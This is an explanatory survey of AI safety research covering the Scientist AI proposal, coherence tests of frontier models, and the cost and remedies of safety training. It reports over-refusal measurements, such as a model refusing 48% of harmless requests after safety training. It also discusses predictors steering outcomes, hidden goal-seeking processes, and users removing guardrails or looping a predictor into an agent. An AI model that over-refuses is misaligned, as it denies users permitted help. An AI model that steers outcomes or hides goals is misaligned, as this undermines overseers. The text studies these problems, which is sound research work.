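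$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.028,$$

which is a probability of about 2.7%.

The answer depends heavily on what the system believes about the sources. If it treated all ten pages as reports from independent laboratories, the same calculation would make it almost certain that the supplement works. Marking the source isn't enough, because the system also has to learn which sources are reliable and which tend to make the same errors.

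A Scientist AI must also learn what "true" means. As in unsupervised elicitation, its hidden variable for a claim could come to track expert opinion instead of truth. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would fit poorly with the measurements, translations, contradictions and other evidence that bear on the same claim, so the correct meaning should give the shortest overall explanation, but they list this as an assumption to test. Krestnikov's small models learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the truth, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption, though a Scientist AI would have measurements that could expose such a rule.

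### One correct answer

In both papers, safety depends on each question having only one correct answer. If several answers did equally well in training, something other than the evidence would have to decide between them, and a hidden goal could do so at no cost. The posterior leaves no such room. For data $D$, the correct answer is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \frac{P(x, y, D)}{P(x, D)}.$$

This works only if the bottom of the fraction is above zero. Suppose someone asks how likely rain is, given that a coin landed both heads and tails. The condition is impossible, so the top and bottom are both zero and the equation doesn't determine the answer. The model could therefore give any answer, which the design was supposed to prevent. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system detect and refuse such questions. When harm is possible, they would also refuse questions whose condition has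 a tiny probability, because numerical errors in a trained network could leave the answer similarly unconstrained.

This restricts some of the most useful questions. Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer protects against self-fulfilling forecasts, but that premise too has zero probability if the data contradict it. A request for research that nobody is likely to write relies on a premise that is improbable by design.

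### A training signal that ignores the effects of answers

A unique target isn't enough if training rewards the model for the effects of its answers. RLHF does this, because it raises the probability of answers that please the rater. For Scientist AI, the data stay fixed during a training run, and nobody may reward a model, or choose one version over another, based on what happened after it answered. The model can still learn to predict the effects of answers. Later events can be added to the data for a future model, but only as things to explain.

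Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence-invariance. To define it, they imagine relabelling future outcomes without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities. A predictor with no stake in the outcome should give the same answers with the labels swapped. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published probability of "up" lies between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. The requirement rules this out, because a mirror-image predictor would steer towards −10, and nothing in the past favours one over the other. It doesn't rule out steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It also gives no protection where the past already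 makes the outcomes different, which is common.

### What the 2026 results prove

The system would also have a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of some specified harm too much. If releasing an answer raised the predicted chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the natural logarithm of the odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. This approach works only if silence is the safe choice, which it might not be in a medical emergency.

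A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises the odds of the harm above a set limit. The main theorem states that at every step $t$ of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor at step } t) \le C \times R.$$

If we group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ is also a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem doesn't help.

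The proof is short because it assumes that $C$ exists and the rest is addition. The safety argument depends on whether the two numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either for a real system. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Manipulating 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, with 100 risky messages each, would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption for a neural network. A single systematic error about what harms vulnerable people could lead a guardrail to approve all 10,000 messages. The researchers answer that such an error must itself be rare and that nothing in training favours it, which is plausible but unproven.

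| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior has no stake in future outcomes, in the sense of the relabelling test | Proved, for a fixed data set and prior |
| With enough training, the model is rarely confident where the posterior isn't | Proved, if the model approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
| With unlimited training, the guarded system is safe | Follows if the model reaches the posterior and the posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail |
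| A dangerous model is unlikely at any point in training | Proved only as the bound $C \times R$; informal arguments that both are small |
| "True" comes to mean true | Informal argument |

The theory also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so neither the guardrail nor the definition of a dangerous predictor accounts for a hazard that the data give no evidence of. The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or tampering with the training data.

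### Competing with agents without becoming one

Much of the demand for AI is for systems that act, and a predictor can't book a flight or run an experiment. Bengio and colleagues reply that science needs less agency than it seems to. The system can generate competing theories and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people can then run that experiment. They also hope the system would learn from less data. A program can generate unlimited practice games of Go from a page of rules, and a good theory of some part of the world could similarly generate training examples.

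For other tasks, the 2026 paper proposes placing the predictor inside ordinary code that runs searches or takes actions under rules people can inspect. The combined system may well be an agent, and the paper leaves the safety of such systems for later work. If competition leads companies to build agents anyway, a predictor could still act as a guardrail by estimating the harm from each action an agent proposes. The predictor would need to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

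Users could also turn a predictor into an agent themselves. A short program could ask what a skilled person would do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Although each answer would be an honest prediction, the loop would still pursue the goal. The proposed defences are to use another copy of the system as a guardrail that refuses dangerous questions, to control who can use the system, and to regulate its use. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone won't be enough. A user could remove the guardrail from an openly downloadable model.

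### How close real training can get

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because more training brings it closer to the posterior over theories, though there is no guarantee of how quickly. They compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, never sure of having found them all. Giving the system every theory scientists have proposed would help, but it wouldn't reveal the ones they have missed. When the proposal appeared in 2025, methods for estimating such a posterior had worked only in narrow fields with short theories.

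A network that falls short of the ideal could also contain a hidden process with goals of its own. Researchers can inspect the system's explanations, and a false explanation should fit badly with its other probabilities and so reduce its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may hold knowledge it can't put into words, so inspecting explanations only partly addresses the problem of inaccessible information that Christiano raised. Their paper reports no trained predictor, and it specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must achieve but not how to build it.

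### Do current models' probabilities fit together?

A perfect Bayesian predictor would give the same answer whether someone asked a question directly or broke it into cases. If $z$ stands for each possible state of something hidden, the cases must add up to the direct answer:

$$\sum_z P(X \mid z)\,P(z) = P(X).$$

Mathematicians call this rule the law of total probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether ordinary frontier models obey it without special training.

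In one question, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model has to judge from limited evidence whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if so and a 37.4% chance if not, which gives

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers, and for the overall 30.7%, in separate conversations so the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. The gap between the direct answer and the calculated one is measured in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Some questions were asked in three wordings, to separate inconsistency that persists across wordings from answers that change with the phrasing.

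| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column covers fewer questions and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. The persistent gap was clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The two best models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, which averaging repeated answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's was persistent. Models that reasoned at greater length weren't more consistent.

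Consistency is useful partly because it can be checked without an answer key. When a model's direct and calculated answers were far apart, its direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth as when they were close. But the check doesn't show which answer to trust. For every model, the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct one less than half the time, so working through hidden variables, as Scientist AI would, doesn't automatically improve accuracy.

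The models rarely confused observing something with causing it, though DeepSeek and GLM each did so once. GLM was asked what share of batteries would hold their charge if technicians charged them all quickly. It answered 37.5%, the rate among batteries the technicians had *chosen* to charge quickly. More of those batteries came from the better production line, so the right answer was 27.5%. A Scientist AI would have to answer this kind of question whenever it predicted what releasing an answer would do.

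## What does alignment cost in computing, time and ability?

The alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is whatever a developer gives up to align a model. The model may lose ability, training may need more computing, people may have to do more work, and the system may be released later. A developer who kept a model as a pure predictor would give up much of what customers pay for, but most alignment methods require smaller sacrifices.

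Papers from 2026 mostly measure lost ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Phi$ for its score. A model that drops from 65 to 63 has paid 2 points, and one that improves has paid a negative tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the same subtraction but count any improvement as zero.

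The subtraction counts every change between the two tests as an effect of alignment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that badly chosen data, poor training settings and tests that are sensitive to small changes can also contribute to the loss.

### Why the cost matters

Paul Christiano helped popularise the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, which separated reducing the tax from getting developers to accept it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell, Bai and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021. Their paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions such as a well-written prompt did not make large models perform worse.

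Evan Hubinger's *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes two ways an alignment method can be competitive. A method is competitive in training if the extra computing, labour and delay it requires don't make a developer fall behind while building the system. It is competitive in performance if the finished system can do what its rivals can.

Developers may not use an alignment method that puts them at a disadvantage. If one company adopts a method that weakens its model or adds a third to its training bill, customers may move to a company that doesn't, which then has more money for its next model. Most of the AI in use would then come from developers who skipped the method, even if all of them would have preferred that everyone use it. Tice and colleagues likewise expect developers to favour methods that reduce ability very little and fit easily into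 existing training.

A rough conversion shows how much computing might matter in such a race. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites an estimate that the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year. If a method multiplies the computing a model needs by $c$, a developer with a fixed budget falls behind by about

$$\frac{\ln c}{\ln 4} \text{ years}.$$

By this measure, doubling the computing is equivalent to a six-month delay, and adding 1% is equivalent to a delay of less than three days. A method that adds only about 1% is very unlikely to determine who wins.

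The argument also depends on the assumption that alignment makes a product worse, or at least no better, but RLHF, the best-known alignment method, is a counterexample. In 2022, OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Companies needed no persuading to adopt RLHF because it improved their products so much.

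RLHF made models better at doing what customers ask, which customers notice immediately, but they may never find out whether a model would deceive its developer in some rare situation. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for protection against rare or hidden failures, where the developer bears the whole burden and customers see little benefit. Developers sometimes accept a delay even for this kind of protection. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after months of the safety work described in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023).

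### Reasoning after safety training

The largest measured losses are in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training, making five passes through 1,000 harmful questions. In one data set, which they called DirectRefusal, every answer had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning written for each question. They tested the model on competition maths, harder school maths and graduate-level science.

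| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The refusals may have taught it to stop thinking early, though the study didn't test this. The training took only about ten minutes on eight processors, but the loss of reasoning ability makes the resulting model uncompetitive.

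SafeChain's average loss of 7 points is less certain than it looks. Nearly half of the loss comes from the competition maths test, which has only 30 problems and on which the model's score fell from 12 to 9. At a 40% success rate on 30 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30} \approx 0.09$, or 9 percentage points. The drop from 12 to 4 with DirectRefusal is much harder to attribute to chance, and scores on the other two tests also fell sharply.

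The loss in ability also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered another reasoning model's score on the science test by only 1 point and reduced its rate of harmful answers from 51% to 42%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the second model did well because a model from the same family had written SafeChain's reasoning.

Models lost much less ability in newer tests. Sun, Liu and colleagues designed a form of reinforcement learning to make models safer without weakening their reasoning, and tested it on distilled versions of DeepSeek R1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Its score on one of the two coding tests fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%, but a gain in general knowledge partly offset this in the average. The averages of the 1.5-billion and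 14-billion models rose slightly. Other safety methods in the same comparison lowered the 7-billion model's average by between 2 and 6 points, far less than the larger model had lost with DirectRefusal.

Whether alignment lowers a model's measured ability can depend on which tests count as tests of ability. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports five test scores for each of four small models before and after safety fine-tuning. Most scores changed by less than 4 points in either direction, but every model gained between 9 and 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gemma 2's average rose by 0.7 points with TruthfulQA included and fell by 1.4 without it. Avoiding falsehoods is arguably both an ability and part of alignment, so neither average is obviously the right one.

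### Adding text to pretraining

Changing the pretraining text has reduced ability less than the worst safety training has, at least in small models. Tice and colleagues tested their post-trained models on seven standard benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. The baseline averaged 0.49. The model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI averaged 0.45, and the two that received these documents late in training averaged 0.47.

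These documents may have lowered the scores simply because they displaced text that suits the benchmarks. The web text was selected partly to do well on four of the seven tests, so almost any addition could lower the scores somewhat. The model with documents about *misaligned* AI throughout scored 0.46, which supports this explanation. The loss was uneven. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while the score for following instructions stayed at 62%.

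*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted the assistant's comments in 51.4 million documents, which added only 0.55% to the training tokens. But writing the comments took another model about 13,000 processor-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model itself. The proportion would be far smaller for a large developer, because larger models take more computing to train while the computing needed to write the comments stays the same. If training a 300-billion-parameter model on the same text took 100 times as much computing, writing the comments would add about 2%. Developers could also reuse the comments for later models.

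The same project needed very little human labelling. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample comments and used them to adjust a model judge until it matched their decisions to accept or reject about 80% of the time. They then used the judge to help choose the model and prompt that produced the rest. The drawback is that no one read more than a tiny fraction of the comments, and the judge's decisions still differed from the reviewers' about one time in five.

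The table brings these measurements together. The scores come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Intervention | Average score before and after | Material added | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples throughout, Tice and colleagues | 49% → 45% | 5.5 billion tokens | About 20,000 for the whole run |
| Good examples in midtraining, Tice and colleagues | 49% → 47% | 0.5 billion tokens | About 20,000 for the whole run |
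| Comments throughout, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Generally preserved | 51.4 million comments, 0.55% more tokens | 6,300 for pretraining and 13,000 for writing |
| DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues | 63% → 32% | 1,000 examples | 1.3 |
| SafeChain, Huang and colleagues | 63% → 56% | 1,000 examples | 2 |
| *SAVeR²*, 7-billion-parameter model | 65.5% → 64.8% | 2,000 examples | – |

### Starting over or changing the model late

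A complete training run for a model like Tice and colleagues' covers roughly 560 billion tokens, with 500 billion in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining, 5.5 billion of synthetic documents and 4 billion in fine-tuning. It takes about 20,000 hours on H100-class processors, or 36 hours per billion tokens. At the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues assume, the run costs about $35,000.

The developer could instead go back to the end of pretraining and repeat only midtraining, or add a final stage of one billion tokens to the finished base model. Either way, the developer has to redo the fine-tuning.

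| Where the developer restarts | Tokens to train on | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 560 billion | 20,000 | $35,000 |
| Midtraining | 54.5 billion | 1,950 | $3,400 |
| A final stage | 5 billion | 180 | $310 |

Starting over takes about ten times as much computing as repeating midtraining and about a hundred times as much as adding a final stage. The estimates for the late options are slightly low, because midtraining uses longer texts, which take more computing per token, and preference training adds about 30 processor-hours. None of the figures includes the computing other models use to write the documents.

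If a developer were about to train a new model anyway, including the documents from the start would add only the 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, which would take about 200 processor-hours, or $340. But developers seldom get such a data set right the first time. Trying ten versions would cost $350,000 if the model were retrained from the beginning each time, and about $3,000 if the documents were added in a final stage of training. Retraining also takes longer for larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each new attempt from the beginning would take about 47 days on 1,024 processors.

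Changes made late in training take little computing only if developers carry them out efficiently. The late stage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took 1,900 processor-hours, about three times as many as the ordinary final stage it replaced. Each annotated document occupied a whole training sequence, so the model spent much of the time processing blank padding. Packing several documents into each sequence would remove most of the extra computing time. The late version also failed to improve the model's choices in moral dilemmas, so saving computing time on a late change is useful only where the change works.

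### What the benchmarks miss

Because Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, a 2-point difference in their average scores might reflect a small loss of ability or none. This weakness is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An average loss of accuracy can be misleading even when the training is repeated, because it can hide large differences between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on preference pairs about company filings. In most pairs the better answer was a long piece of analysis. The model then did three tasks that needed exact, brief answers. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing, 3.5 at writing instructions for a software tool, and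 30 at sorting queries into five categories. The average loss of about 11 points isn't close to the loss on any of the three tasks. The training wasn't about safety, but safety training could plausibly cause similarly uneven losses, since many safety data sets also favour one style of answer.

A scoring rule can also make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy at extracting details appeared to fall to 62%. The model had begun to write section names differently, and the scoring program accepted only exact matches. When Yuan counted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer, accuracy was 99%.

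Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Tests of maths and knowledge can't detect this, so Sun, Liu and colleagues measured it with requests that only look harmful. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of these before safety training and 48% afterwards. Judging by its safety scores, this is the same version whose average ability fell by only 0.7 points. A model can therefore have almost no alignment tax by the usual formula and still refuse nearly half of such requests. Adding training on these requests lowered the rate to 22%, still more than four times the original rate.

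Pretraining methods can also make models refuse harmless prompts. In tests for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the model from *Safety Pretraining* refused 33% of these prompts, while small models trained with different versions of the comments refused between 14% and 17%. Most of the difference seems to come from later training. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the base model from *Safety Pretraining* on their own conversations, it refused 17%, but became easier to jailbreak.

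Counting refusals still misses answers that are merely less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, argue that ordinary benchmarks seldom trigger a model's safety training and so can't show what it costs when it is active. They gave four large models harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in English and five other languages. For comparison, they used copies of the models from which they had removed the internal direction behind refusals. Another model judged which of the two answers was more helpful, and the cost was the share of cases in which the altered copy won:

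$$\text{Cost} = P(\text{altered copy preferred to the safety-trained model}).$$

On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained only a small part of the loss from safety training. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one often gave less practical detail or covered less of the subject. The altered copies are a stand-in for models that never had safety training, but Yoon and colleagues checked that removing the refusals hadn't damaged performance in some languages more than in others.

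The drawbacks of alignment were usually greater outside English, and in many cases speakers of those languages also got weaker protection against harmful answers. With Qwen3, the drawbacks appeared very small for speakers of some languages because its safety training had largely failed to take effect in those languages.

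## How can the cost of alignment be reduced?

Safety training can weaken a model's other skills in several ways, and each explanation has led to a different remedy.

One reason alignment can make a model worse at other tasks is forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that makes refusals more likely also shifts parameters the model needs for maths or code. The safety data contain no maths problems, so the training does not correct these shifts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare this to forgetting in networks that learn one task after another.

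Other models write most example refusals, and training a model on wording unlike its own also seems to reduce its accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the short, uniform refusals in the DirectRefusal dataset. As they raised the number of examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to maths problems looked less like its original ones, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Forgetting would produce the same result, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of wording from that of forgetting.

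Fine-tuning changes whole answers even though only a few words decide whether an answer is safe. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small model's predictions on harmful requests with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after the 30th. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of a refusal equal weight, so it mostly trains the model on wording that has little to do with safety.

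### Replay, averaging and projection

The oldest remedy is replay, in which developers mix examples of old skills into the new training. OpenAI did this in its 2022 work on RLHF by continuing next-token prediction on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Another early remedy is to average the parameters from before and after safety training:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

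With $\lambda = 0.5$, this undoes half of every change, including the changes that made the model safer.

Projection tries to remove only the part of each update that harms other skills. It uses gradients. A gradient has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast a loss would rise if that parameter increased, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient of the safety loss is $g_s = (1, -3)$, and the gradient of the loss on maths problems is $g_m = (1, 1)$. A safety update of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_s$, which changes the maths loss by about

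$$-\eta\, g_m \cdot g_s = -\eta\,(1 - 3) = 2\eta.$$

The maths loss rises, so the model gets worse at maths. Projection subtracts the component of the safety gradient that lies along the maths gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_m}{\lVert g_m \rVert^2}\, g_m = (1,-3) - \frac{-2}{2}\,(1,1) = (2,-2).$$

An update along $(2,-2)$ leaves the maths loss unchanged, because $g_m \cdot \tilde{g}_s = 2 - 2 = 0$. It lowers the safety loss by $\eta\, g_s \cdot \tilde{g}_s = 8\eta$, whereas the original update would have lowered it by $\eta\lVert g_s\rVert^2 = 10\eta$, so projection keeps 80% of the progress on safety. These figures hold only for small steps. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, projection would leave no update.

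Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They estimated each from up to 200 examples and recalculated it regularly as the model changed. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after fine-tuning and preference training on safety data.

| Method | Harmful requests handled safely | Following instructions | Short factual questions | General knowledge |
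|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| With averaging | 73.4% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 72.9% |
| With replay | 73.2% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 70.9% |
| With projection | 97.1% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 70.6% |

Averaging and replay recovered some ability but lost much of the safety. Projection kept the safety and nearly all of the ability to follow instructions, but the model lost more of its general knowledge than it did with ordinary training. This is a risk of protecting chosen skills, since the method does not protect skills the developer leaves out.

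The paper's headline figure, a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, overstates the benefit of projection. It averages relative changes on ten tests, and about 86% of the rise comes from the short factual questions, where the score went from 0.5% to 3.0%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, projection recovered about 14 of the 24 points lost in following instructions, but the model safely handled 46% of harmful requests from real conversations, compared with 59% with ordinary training.

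Projection increased fine-tuning time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while replay took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording causes the damage, the model can rephrase the safety data before it trains on them. Xie and colleagues had their model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original when the new version was too long or commented on the instructions instead of following them. Then they fine-tuned the model as usual. Its average reasoning score was 57.8% before any safety training.

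| Safety data | Reasoning after training on the original text | Reasoning after training on the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Rewriting helped in every case, though the model still lost at least 9 points. Rewriting made DirectRefusal's repetitive text more varied as well as more familiar, and the variety may explain part of the gain. Rewriting STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning about each request, added only 3.4 points.

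In a better test of the explanation, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The amount of training hardly changed, so forgetting caused by the amount of training can't explain the rise. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's other experiment appears to show an accuracy of 16.4% for the same 600 original examples.

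Rewriting also made the models somewhat less safe. With DirectRefusal, the share of jailbreak prompts handled safely fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while the reasoning score rose from 47.0% to 60.1%. The reasoning score had been 68.4% before safety training.

### Training on the model's own answers

Even text that a model wrote itself goes out of date as training changes the model. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the current model write a new answer at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same request and answer, along with an extra instruction such as to refuse harmful requests. At each token, the copy gives its probabilities for the next one, and the model being trained moves towards them. The loss for an answer $y$ to a request $q$ is

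$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid \text{instruction}, q, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big).$$

In an invented example, the model opens its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, while the copy gives "I" a probability of 95%. The loss at that token is about 2.0. At a later token, the model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, the copy gives them 88% and 12%, and the loss is about 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on the words where an instruction to be safe makes a difference, and no one has to mark them.

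How well the method works depends on the instruction. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and counted how often each turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. They tested three instructions in training, with rates from 9% to 78%, and those with higher rates produced safer models. For harmless requests, they instructed the copy to be helpful instead.

The researchers trained five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they used SafeChain, whose answers come from a larger model, and ThinkSafe, in which a model writes its own refusals once and then trains on them. The results are averages over the five models.

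| Training | Harmful answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 64.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 67.9% |

The method lowered reasoning scores by less than half a point on average, but another group measured larger losses four months later. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models, which lost between 1.0 and 2.9 points. ThinkSafe preserved reasoning better than this method did on both Qwen3 models.

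*EOPSA* offers two explanations for the remaining damage. First, the further the model has gone into an unsafe answer, the less often the copy can steer it back, so the copy's guidance becomes unreliable. Second, much of the difference between the model and the copy is stylistic. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total loss, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety.

The researchers therefore stopped each answer at 128 tokens early in training, and allowed longer ones once the copy could rescue at least 75% of them. They also trained only on tokens where the copy's preferred word signalled caution, such as "But" or "Wait" in place of "The", or a word like "illegal". A language model listed these words in advance. For the smallest model, this left about 7 tokens per example, instead of about 800 with the full method. The three models' reasoning scores changed by −1.1, −0.4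 and +0.1 points, and all three were safer on average than with the full method. Scores on single tests varied by up to about 3 points between runs, so some of the advantage in reasoning may be chance. One model refused 15% of harmless requests after training, up from 1%.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* combines several remedies with reinforcement learning. For each harmful request, GPT-4o scores the model's response on four criteria, using guidelines that another model wrote for that request. The criteria are whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful and safe advice. People who scored a sample of the responses agreed with GPT-4o 90% to 94% of the time.

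The researchers chose requests of moderate difficulty for each model, much as self-play methods do with their problems. They had the model try each request several times, defined difficulty as one minus its average reward, and dropped the easiest tenth. They then sampled the rest with weights

$$w \propto e^{-(d - d^*)^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $d$ is the difficulty, and $d^*$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. A request two standard deviations from the mean is about 14% as likely to be included as one at the mean. With randomly chosen requests, training never settled.

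*SAVeR²* also trains on maths, coding and other general problems, which makes it a form of replay. It projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for those problems. In the two-parameter example, a safety gradient of $(3, 1)$ would already improve maths, so *SAVeR²* leaves it unchanged. The projection that Sun, Zhang and colleagues use would reduce it to $(1,-1)$, which would no longer improve maths.

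To keep projection from removing too much of the safety gradient, the researchers use only the general problems that conflict least with that gradient. This may give the least protection to the skills most at odds with safety training, which might be one reason the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one coding test. Projection raised that model's scores modestly, from 90.6% to 93.1% in maths and from 32.5% to 33.7% in coding.

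This is the only one of these methods with results for a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. The model's general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3% after the researchers applied the method. They don't give its maths or coding scores.

### Steering pretraining with a small set of examples

Aligned text added late in pretraining can change a model cheaply, but developers have to guess which text will help. *Learning What to Predict* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) describes Value-Based Pre-Training (V-pretraining), which uses a small set of examples to adjust the prediction task during training. The main model still learns only by predicting text, but a much smaller network, the task designer, changes what counts as the right prediction. If the next word in a document is "truth", the usual target gives "truth" a probability of 100%. The designer might change this to 90% for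 "truth" and 10% for "facts".

The designer learns from examples of the ability that developers want. If $g_p$ is the gradient from the prediction task and $g_e$ is the gradient of the loss on those examples, then one small update changes the loss on the examples by about

$$-\eta\, g_e \cdot g_p.$$

Projection uses the same dot product to avoid damaging a skill, while the designer tries to maximize it. If $g_e = (1,1)$, a target that produces the gradient $(1,2)$ is better than one that produces $(2,0)$, because it lowers the loss by about $3\eta$ instead of $2\eta$. The examples never update the main model directly, so about a thousand of them can influence every step of a long run.

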